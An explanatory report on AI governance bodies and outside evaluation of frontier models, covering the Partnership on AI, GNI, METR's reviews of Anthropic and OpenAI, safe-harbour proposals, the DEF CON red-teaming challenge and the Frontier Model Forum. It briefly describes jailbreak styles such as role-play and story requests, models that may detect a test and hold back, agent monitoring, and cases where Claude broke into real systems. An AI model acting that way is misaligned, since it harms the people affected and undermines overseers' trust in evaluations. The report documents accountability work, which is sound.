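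No Chinese developer is on the 2025 list, so the Partnership has no direct way to influence the companies behind some of the world's most widely used open models. It may be able to influence them indirectly through Concordia AI, a safety organisation that joined in 2025, has offices in Beijing and Singapore, and advises AI companies. Singapore's government had more success in involving Chinese developers, whose employees contributed to its research agenda without having to join an American organisation.

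In December 2025 the Partnership on AI announced an 18-member European steering committee, its first regional body. At the time, 25 of the Partnership's 140 partners had headquarters in the European Union or the United Kingdom. The committee advises on strategy and partnerships, and its work includes auditing, monitoring AI agents, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Seven members work for large businesses, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon. The others come mostly from research institutes and non-profits. Mozilla is the closest the committee has to a digital-rights organisation.

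### Guidance on releasing foundation models

Two of the Partnership's projects took up ideas from the 2018 report. One is the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, which has collected more than 1,000 public reports of AI failures. The other is a set of norms for publishing AI research, which covers when to withhold a result. The Partnership's most detailed work on security is the *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, first released in October 2023. A foundation model is a large general model that other people can build applications on.

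According to *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the Partnership on AI's safety-critical steering committee began meeting on the subject in 2022, and the project formally started in April 2023 with a workshop that IBM co-hosted. A 15-person working group met that summer. Eight members worked for AI developers or other technology companies, five for research institutes and think tanks, and two for the Partnership. People from more than 40 institutions contributed to the project. No digital-rights organisation was in the working group, though Esha Bhandari of the ACLU sat on the steering committee.

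A developer using the guidance chooses one of three types of model, from specialised to frontier, and one of four types of release. A website then lists up to 22 guidelines, with more for capable and widely available models. Most guidelines set a minimum and suggest ways to exceed it. On security, the guidance recommends that developers look for weaknesses that would let someone steal or leak a model, and use red teaming to find new risks. It also recommends that they release frontier models in stages and restrict access until they can demonstrate adequate safeguards.

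Much of the wording leaves the hard decisions to the developer. For instance, the makers of specialised models should have cybersecurity "aligned to the model's low generalized risk", a standard that no developer could clearly fail. For research releases of frontier models, hiring independent auditors is a suggestion beyond the minimum. The categories are also out of date. In 2023, one sign of a frontier model was that its provider let it act directly in the real world, which ordinary coding agents now do routinely.

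The Partnership on AI (2023) published the guidance a week before the UK's AI Safety Summit and invited comments until January 2024. Commenters argued that responsibility should extend beyond the original developer, particularly when anyone can download and modify a model. The Partnership responded in July 2024 with advice on open models. By November 2024 it had expanded the guidance to cover companies that adapt models, host them or build applications with them.

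Companies that changed their behaviour because of the guidance are much harder to find. The Partnership published praise from ten people, all of whom were current or former board members or had helped with the work. In 2023 it planned a public reporting process that would give yearly examples of how developers applied the guidance. Its ten-year timeline lists only the guidance's release, but includes such examples for other projects: Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on the treatment of workers who label data, Meta cited its publication norms when releasing the language model OPT-175B, and 16 organisations reported on how they used its framework for AI-generated media.

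Developers may have used the guidance without saying so, but many of its practices were already common among the companies in the working group. The guidance may turn out to have more influence through regulation. In *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the Partnership on AI offered it to the EU's AI Office as a model, and then took part in drafting the EU code of practice.

### Access Now's case for leaving

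Access Now joined the Partnership in about 2019, hoping to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", and resigned in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it was polite about what it had learned from other members and based its decision on two premises.

Access Now had found no sign that the Partnership had "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or got them to consult civil society systematically. Lyons replied in an interview with VentureBeat that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years and that changing an industry took time. Lyons said members had already made "incremental choices" as a result of taking part, such as Facebook and Microsoft joining a contest to detect deepfakes. Lyons also mentioned work on fairness but would not name the companies involved.

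On the evidence available in 2020, Access Now was right that the Partnership had not changed its members' practices much. Joining a contest is a small change, and nobody can check a claim about an unnamed company. The Partnership's record looked worse after June 2020, when Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to the police during mass protests in the United States. Campaigners had been demanding bans on the technology, while the Partnership had taken no position. Access Now's argument is weaker now, because DeepMind's new rules for data workers were a real change of practice. But the Partnership itself is the source for most of these successes, and few of them required much of a company.

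Access Now also argued that a document written for everyone could not express the views of a group that wanted some technologies banned. It opposed facial recognition and other biometric tools that enable mass surveillance, and rejected approaches based on ethics or risk management. The Partnership's only publication on facial recognition had been an educational resource. Lyons explained that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

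The Partnership did sometimes oppose a technology outright. In 2020 it published a paper arguing that the US Bureau of Prisons should not use PATTERN, a risk-assessment tool that helped decide which prisoners to release early. But PATTERN belonged to a government agency, while Amazon and Microsoft, which both had seats on the board, sold facial recognition. So the Partnership is still unlikely to call for a ban on something its main corporate members sell. Lyons also confirmed that it had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies, a subject that the 2018 report had left out too.

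Even if both premises are true, it does not follow that a rights group should leave. The ACLU campaigned for the same bans and stayed. Bhandari publicly supported the model guidance while saying that "we urgently need updated regulation", and later joined the Partnership's board. As a member, the ACLU could try to influence drafts and still campaign. The strongest reason to leave is probably the staff time that meetings take. Access Now said it wanted to put its efforts where they would achieve most, and governments were then becoming more willing to ban facial recognition. Leaving was a sensible choice for a group with few people working on AI, though the Partnership then had one fewer member willing to argue for a ban.

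### The Global Network Initiative and its assessments

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, asks more of companies than the Partnership does. Its members are technology companies, human-rights groups, investors and academics. The companies commit to principles on free expression and privacy, then have to show the other members what they have done to follow them.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) assesses how its member companies respond when a government tells them to censor something or hand over information about a user. Each company presents evidence of how it has applied GNI's principles, and representatives of the different kinds of member decide whether it has complied. Bennett Freeman, who helped found GNI, writes in an article for the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that the assessments do not cover a company's commercial use of its customers'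 data or its own decisions about which posts to remove. He thinks GNI has lost credibility because people assume that it protects privacy and expression online in general.

The system also depends on companies being free to talk. EFF helped negotiate GNI's creation and stayed a member for five years. Help Net Security's *EFF leaves the Global Network Initiative* quotes EFF as saying that, in confidential meetings, rights experts described the dangers that vulnerable people faced, and companies in turn were frank about how far they could protect them. In 2013, the public learned about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, but the companies could not tell their fellow members what the government had made them do.

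EFF resigned from the Global Network Initiative (GNI) on 10 October 2013. It said it could no longer sign joint statements when it knew that the companies were withholding crucial information about government orders. It also doubted that even an independent audit of a company would uncover weaknesses that a government had secretly created (EFF, 2013). EFF and GNI largely agreed about policy. GNI had joined a call for more openness about surveillance in July, and according to its *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform* (2013), it asked Congress for reform in November.

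An AI body that assessed developers' defences against foreign spies would face the same difficulty, since some of the relevant intelligence is classified. Its civil-society members might have to approve a company's security without seeing the most important evidence.

GNI also lost an academic member. Labowitz and Posner (2016), in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, objected that GNI had agreed too early on terms for admitting telecommunications companies, when it lacked the money, staff and governance to deal with its existing problems. Adding members can leave an organisation less able to check each one, even if it looks stronger.

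### A shared test

MLCommons, an engineering consortium, avoids some of these arguments by giving its members something to build. Its member companies and universities develop shared ways to measure AI systems, including AILuminate, a set of benchmarks for risk and reliability. The simplest tests of this kind send a chatbot prompts that might draw out a dangerous answer, then grade the replies.

Members of a working group must agree which hazards to test for, how to word the prompts, what makes an answer unsafe and how many unsafe answers a good grade allows. Engineers can try out each proposal on real models before they decide. If they still disagree, they can vote on whether to keep a prompt or where to set a threshold. A vote could not have settled Access Now's dispute over facial recognition in this way, because the two sides disagreed about whether anyone should sell the technology.

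A test grade is more definite than most guidance. A company with a poor grade has something to explain, and customers can compare it with its rivals. But people who can write prompts and analyse results have the most influence over such a test, and few campaign groups employ many such people. A developer can also tune a model to pass a familiar test without making it much safer. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI held a joint workshop on AI safety in 2024, and the Partnership announced in April 2026 that MLCommons had joined as a partner.

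### What a review of 40 similar bodies found

Other industries have had organisations like these for much longer. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 international bodies in which companies and civil-society groups together set standards affecting human rights. Most dealt with farming, forestry, mining or consumer goods, and GNI was the only one devoted to technology. MSI Integrity, which grew out of a clinic at Harvard Law School, had studied such bodies for a decade. Its researchers interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules and procedures, and watched some of the bodies at work.

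They concluded that these bodies had failed to hold companies to account, although they were often good places to learn, experiment and build trust. Only 13% of those that published the make-up of their main governing body gave seats to the people whose rights were at stake, such as farm workers or internet users. Most did not require unannounced inspections, and almost a third had no procedure for hearing complaints from victims. Of the 20 oldest, only five had directly measured their effect on the people whose rights were at stake in the previous five years.

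The review also helps explain Access Now's frustration. Civil-society members usually need a majority or a consensus to change anything, so companies that prefer the existing rules can wait. Long technical meetings use up the time of groups with small budgets. Several groups had left such bodies because of inaction and the resources that membership consumed. MSI Integrity argued that governments should treat the existence of one of these bodies as a sign that regulation is missing. It also recommended giving workers and affected communities control of companies, which goes well beyond what its evidence about voluntary standards supports.

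Freeman replied that the founders of GNI and similar bodies meant only to supplement governments and promised no more than a first set of standards. It is also hard to prove that such a body prevented an abuse, because nothing visible happens when it succeeds. Both points are fair, but Freeman was on GNI's board until 2020 and conceded many of its faults.

ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards, defended the evidence for such standards in its *Response to MSI Integrity report*, pointing to a collection of more than 700 studies of their use and effects. It said the standards could prevent the worst practices, raise small farmers' profits and protect forests, and that the report should have distinguished more between bodies. This does not really answer the report's main criticism, since ISEAL agreed that standards alone could do only a limited amount for human rights.

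The Partnership on AI was not among the 40 bodies MSI Integrity studied, all of which had some way of checking that members followed the standards, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure. The Partnership's guidance has none. If bodies with such checks struggled to control their members, there is little reason to expect more from one without them. The Partnership is better equipped for what, according to the review, such bodies did well. According to the Partnership's timeline, talks among its members in 2019 inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a separate group that works on showing where images and videos came from.

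The Partnership is setting up a public Global AI Progress Hub to gather better evidence of its field's results. Organisations will report their actions and the outcomes there, and an annual report will assess whether those actions made a difference. A working group that includes people from outside the membership will guide the method. Because the hub relies on self-reporting, the reliability of the assessment will depend largely on whether the assessors can check what organisations report. The Partnership's strategic plan for 2027 to 2031 concentrates on human connection, well-being and shared prosperity, so security may get less attention than it did in 2023.

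## Outside access to models for testing and research

Outside testing is meant to replace self-reporting. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, says that under the usual practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". An outsider who can test a company's model or read its records can contradict the company's account. What the outsider can find out depends on the access they are given, and their contract with the company mostly determines how much of it the public learns.

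### Degrees of access

Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, and a single transcript of it helping with an attack proves that it can. Proving that a model is safe is much harder, because a model that fails to produce something dangerous in a test may still be able to. The tester may have asked badly, a separate filter may have blocked the answer, or the model may have detected the test and held back. Better access helps testers rule out some of these explanations.

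| Access | What an outsider can establish | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | That a particular failure can happen | Whether the model or a filter refused, and whether the company has since changed either |
| Downloadable weights | How the model behaves without filters or after retraining, in tests that others can repeat exactly | The training data and the company's unreleased models |
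| Early access | What a new model can do while there is still time to delay or change the release | How the company trained it, and whether the final version differs |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the company's evidence supports its safety claims | Anything the outsider does not know to ask for |
| Work inside the company | How safeguards operate in practice | Anything the company keeps separate, and changes after the visit |

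Outsiders with early access often get a version of the model with fewer safeguards, so that filters do not hide its abilities. They can also check a company's experiments instead of running their own. According to METR's *Updates*, METR recommended changes in 2025 to the experiments OpenAI used to assess gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, and published what OpenAI did in response.

Internal documents let an outsider study the company as well as the model. They can show things that prompting the model can't reveal, such as how much of its agents' work the company monitors and who reads the alerts. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff, though it chose most of what METR saw.

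An outside researcher working inside a company can look for evidence without asking for each item. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes a test from 21 July to 11 August. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research could read OpenAI's code, internal documentation and monitoring system's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen employees. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked this. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI added that it now monitors every reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

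Preparing records for outside reviewers can reveal problems that a company has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might have discovered the gap even if it hadn't had to share the records with METR.

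### What the contract settles

Most access beyond public use comes with a confidentiality agreement. Companies have good reason to require one, because evaluators that hold secrets are attractive targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

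Secrecy can also prevent an evaluator's colleagues from checking the work. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and wrote a 26-page report. Anthropic received the full report. According to METR's March 2026 summary, only some of METR's staff received a copy, with parts removed.

An outside evaluator's right to publish depends on how much control the contract gives the company. If the company has a veto, it can block a review entirely. If it can only redact, a well-written contract lets it remove confidential facts but not the conclusion. The contract may also let the evaluator say that the company removed something and whether it mattered. This is a small concession for the company, and without it readers cannot tell a complete review from a heavily cut one.

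A failure to find flaws means more when testers have had longer to look. Three weeks is long enough to find flaws in a monitoring system but probably too short to show that few remain. A company that has already set its release date also has little reason to wait for early testers to finish.

Pay for outside testers varies. METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it does accept free access to their models. People disagree about how this affects its independence. Public events and bounty schemes may offer prizes, and many academics pay for their own accounts.

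The contract also protects testers legally, because it gives them written permission to attack the system and sets out what is allowed. Someone with an ordinary account has only the terms of service, which typically forbid much of what a tester needs to do, such as getting around safeguards. In the United States, a tester may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers.

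### GPT-2 and its university partners

OpenAI's GPT-2 was an early trial of controlled access to a language model. The company announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

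Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI shared larger versions of the model with four groups of academics under a non-commercial legal agreement, which it published so that other developers could adapt it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the work. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's writing. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, which has a centre on terrorism and extremism, looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could detect the model's output after the model was trained further, and the University of Oregon studied bias.

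The Middlebury researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist material, and the resulting models could generate propaganda for each ideology. In Cornell's research, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to publish the full one, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

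This was a collaboration, because OpenAI used the academics' findings in a release decision. It is less clear that bad results would have stopped the release, since OpenAI published the model even though the Middlebury study had shown that extremists could adapt it. The decision also mattered less by then, as two graduate students had released their own copy of the full-sized model in August.

The partners were all universities. One of them studied extremism, but none spoke for the people whom propaganda or surveillance would target.

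### The public test at DEF CON

In August 2023, thousands of people looked for flaws in chatbots at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. Three non-profits organised the event: Humane Intelligence, SeedAI and AI Village, which runs the conference's AI programme. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, and Scale AI built the testing platform. The White House announced the event in May and supported it.

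Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, invent a law or make a discriminatory statement. The platform concealed which company's model was answering. SeedAI brought more than 200 students, many of them from community colleges, so the testers were more varied than a typical company red team.

Humane Intelligence's *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge: Transparency Report* (2024) counted 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Judges accepted about 2,700 of these, or about 15%, as successful attacks. That figure does not measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because participants were trying to cause failures, had little time and chose their own challenges. The more useful finding is that many of the best attacks looked like normal requests, such as to play a role or write a story,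 which makes them hard to filter without annoying honest users. People could also draw out false or biased answers accidentally by including a mistaken assumption in their question.

The event gave many people their first chance to test these models with the companies' permission. But participants had no more access than the public, so they could not examine a model's internals or turn off its safeguards. The companies did not have to fix anything the participants found, and most had released newer models by the time the report came out in 2024.

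In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that people used the term "red-teaming" for exercises with very different aims, testers and rules for reporting results. They warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". This criticism applies less to the DEF CON exercise, whose organisers published the challenges and results, than to a company that says it has red-teamed a model but gives no details.

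AI Village changed the format in 2024. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report that 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To win a cash prize, they had to show that the model's documentation gave a wrong or incomplete account of what it could do. A panel from the institute judged the reports and decided how to correct the documentation. This gave the developer specific claims to answer, although an institute that already publishes its weights and training data has less to lose from such testing than a company that keeps its model secret.

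### Safe harbour and flaw reports

Most academics who test commercial models have no contract with the developer, and some have lost their accounts. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce frames from films. In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI accused the New York Times of paying someone to "hack" its products, after the newspaper had prompted ChatGPT to reproduce Times articles as evidence for a copyright suit.

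The next month Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, with Southen among them, proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules. They asked companies for two separate commitments:

1. A legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue researchers who followed its published rules on disclosing flaws.
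2. A technical safe harbour, under which it would not suspend their accounts for such work, or would at least offer an independent appeal.

The second commitment is harder for companies to make, because a researcher trying to extract instructions for a weapon looks just like a criminal doing the same. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or another trusted body could vouch for researchers in advance. They also noted that several companies already promised not to sue people who reported conventional security flaws, such as a way to steal passwords. Those promises generally did not cover research on biased or dangerous answers. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and journalists signed an open letter in support.

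The proposal drew on digital-rights work. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, had earlier called for a safe harbour for research on social media platforms.

A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addressed what should happen after someone finds a flaw. It noted that the same attack often works on several companies' models, yet a researcher has to contact each company separately, may get no answer, and often has no agreed way to describe the flaw. The paper proposed a standard report form with rules for testers, disclosure programmes at every developer that cover more than conventional security, and a centre that would pass each report to everyone affected. Computer security has had such coordinating centres since the late 1980s.

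Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. In 2024 Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for ways to bypass its safeguards across many subjects. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat its biological safeguards on every question in a set, but it chose the participants and made them sign a confidentiality agreement. Programs like these pay for answers to questions the company has chosen, so neither would help a researcher who wants to study surveillance or discrimination.

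The broadest promise came through regulation. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing a model and publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as personal data and advance notice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

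The signatories therefore have a version of both safe harbours, but it is narrower than the campaigners wanted. The developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the code does not define in practical terms how much access is enough. A student or small rights group that tests a model without applying may have no protection. The shared reporting centre still did not exist in 2026.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

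Anthropic has given METR much more access than the public gets. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed a series of them since October 2025. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR read the unredacted report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It also judged whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable.

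These reviews have led to corrections. In May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that its model Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, largely because later tests had shown the model's limits. METR then wrote a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

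In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models probably cannot do much in secret and that the company's safeguards would probably stop most of the harm.

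On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to the company's safeguards or training. They considered the report itself "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have revealed a higher risk.

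This is weak reassurance, because models soon become more capable. The internal version also contained examples, withheld from the public, that made Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the published report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, which is a strong argument for letting an independent reviewer read the full text.

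Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. It suggested changes, and METR altered some wording without changing its conclusions. By then, Anthropic had announced different terms for future work. *An update on independent evaluators*, which it published on 15 October 2026, said that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" to narrow the gap between what evaluators and Anthropic's own staff understand about its systems.

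Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. It can still require them to remove sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, drawing on a large amount of private data. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but in November Anthropic used its power to redact the report, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the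 right to disclose that material had been redacted, and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This finding is awkward for Anthropic, so its publication suggests that the promise to give up the veto had some value.

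Deeper access has left the public with less of the evidence. In October, METR saw relatively little and published its whole review. In November, it saw far more but could show readers only a minority of the evidence that had persuaded it. Anthropic's reason for withholding the rest is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would help its rivals and might make the field more dangerous. But readers must now rely on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

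In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". An accountant can compare a company's books with accepted rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make safety claims in a form that someone could clearly confirm or refute. While the methods are immature, other researchers need to see the evidence to improve them, so heavy redaction does more harm than it would in an ordinary audit.

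Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in banks. Gyges is right that the comparison fails, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. But "no" goes too far, because METR has made the company correct a report and has published conclusions less favourable than the company's own. METR has no power over Anthropic itself, but it can inform people who do.

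METR's reviews also cover only selected subjects. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that for eleven months it had run no filters against biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The disclosure was in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, which neither of METR's reviews covered.

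### Attempts at a shared standard

METR can compare companies when several of them give it access at the same time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents inside a developer might operate without its permission. METR stated that no company had removed anything that mattered to the report's conclusions, except where the text said otherwise. A standard for access would let different evaluators make such comparisons.

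Several bodies have written guidance on outside assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and others at 28 institutions, sets out eight principles. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, these include independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (aiflow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a playbook in May 2026 on how outsiders should test a model's abilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, lists three uses for outside assessments: to confirm a developer's claims, to add an independent method, and to supply expertise the developer lacks.

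The guidance with the widest official backing is a July 2026 best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), a network of government institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later focused on the science of measurement. The document may help evaluators run comparable tests, but it does not require companies to give evaluators access to their models.

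These arrangements don't set a common standard for access. OpenAI and Anthropic each negotiated their own terms with METR, and a December 2026 deadline for companies to hire auditors leaves little time to agree on one. Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report at OpenAI and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Redacted reviews are hard to repeat because nobody else can examine the same evidence.

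### Who gets in

Very few organisations have deep access. Besides METR, Anthropic names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says it is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. At OpenAI, the two researchers who tested the monitoring system came from METR and Redwood Research. METR had commitments of about $71 million from a recent fundraising round in August 2026, so it can probably grow. But much of what the public knows about what happens inside these companies will still come from METR, a small non-profit.

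No digital-rights organisation is among the named evaluators, partly because of the criteria. Anthropic asks for expertise in measuring what frontier models can do, which EFF or Access Now would have to hire. The confidentiality terms also poorly suit groups whose work is largely telling the public what they know. EFF left the Global Network Initiative over secrecy and would face a similar problem as an embedded evaluator.

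The choice of evaluators also affects which questions get asked. METR studies loss of control, and SecureBio studies biological risks. A rights group might ask how well a developer detects customers who use its model to identify protesters, or what it does when a government is the customer. Answering these questions would require internal records but little skill in testing models, so a company could give access to a rights group and a technical evaluator together. For now, rights groups mostly have only the access the public has, so a safe harbour for people without contracts would matter more to them than to METR.

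## Bodies run by the companies themselves

Rival developers can sometimes help each other more than an outside evaluator can. An attacker who gets around one model's safeguards will often try the same method on other models, so a competitor may be able to warn a developer before it is attacked. Six developers exchange such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an association they fund and govern. Three of the six are also planning a body that would set safety standards for the industry.

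### Why rivals share, and why they keep others out

An invented example shows why sharing is difficult. Three companies each hold a report about a new kind of attack. A company that shares its report loses 2 points, through lawyers' time, embarrassment and help to competitors, and each of the other two companies gains 3. If all three share, each company gains 6 from its rivals' reports and loses 2 by sharing its own, for a net gain of 4. The table gives one company's result.

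| Rivals that share | Result if the company shares | Result if it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 6 |

The three companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each is 2 points better off if it doesn't share information, whatever its rivals do, but if none of them shares, each gets 0 points instead of the 4 it would get if they all did.

Reciprocity can change the result. Suppose new reports come in every month, and each company keeps sharing only if both others shared the month before. A company that withholds gets 6 points this month instead of 4, but nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if the exchange has at least a one-in-three chance of surviving each month, because the monthly 4 points then add up to 6 or more on average. But the rivals have to notice when a company withholds, and a company that sends no reports may be hiding an attack or may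 not have suffered one.

A trusted intermediary makes reciprocity easier. It can remove the sender's name from a report, decide what to pass on, and keep a record of who contributes. If this lowers what a company loses by sharing from 2 to 1, each company gets 5 when all three share, and reciprocity can last as long as the exchange has at least a one-in-six chance of surviving each month.

Leaks have the opposite effect. Suppose that each recipient has a 10% chance of leaking a report and that a leak reduces the sender's gain by 10. Each recipient then reduces the sender's gain by 1 on average, and without an intermediary, each company's gain when all share falls from 4 to 2. If the companies admit outsiders who read the reports but have none to offer, two outsiders reduce each company's gain to 0, and a third turns it into a loss.

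If an outsider had a report worth 3 to each company, the benefit would outweigh the extra risk. Access Now might be such an outsider because of its helpline. But companies making this calculation count only their own gains. A report may be worth most to somebody outside the group, such as a hospital that uses vulnerable software, and the companies in this example have no reason to share it with them.

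Companies fear that sharing information will bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, though nobody has measured the drawbacks and benefits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect such consequences.

### The model from cybersecurity

In 1998, a US presidential directive encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up intermediaries of this kind, called information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Financial firms opened the first one in 1999. Members usually pay a fee that helps fund a staff of analysts.

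When a bank's security team spots a fraudulent email campaign, it can send the centre the senders' addresses and the malicious files. The analysts compare these with reports from other members, remove details that would identify the bank, and send an alert. Other banks can then block the same addresses, perhaps before the fraudsters reach them. Each report has a colour label showing how far recipients may share it. For example, they must keep a red report to themselves but may publish a clear one.

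In 2018, Brundage and colleagues proposed copying these centres for AI, but the approach doesn't fully suit the field. Leaks can do more damage because a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, works for anyone who has it, whereas a list of one fraudster's email addresses is of little use to another. Anonymity is also harder to provide. A bank is one of thousands, but only a handful of companies make frontier models, so the details of an attack may be enough to identify the sender.

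In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI centre of this type, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, advised Congress in June 2026 to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. He said it is quicker to build on relationships in which people already trust each other (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). This is plausible, although the Forum is itself one of the existing channels.

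### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives three conditions for membership: a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. The first condition excludes practically every university, rights group and think tank. In June 2026 the Forum still had only these six members, so it did not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer.

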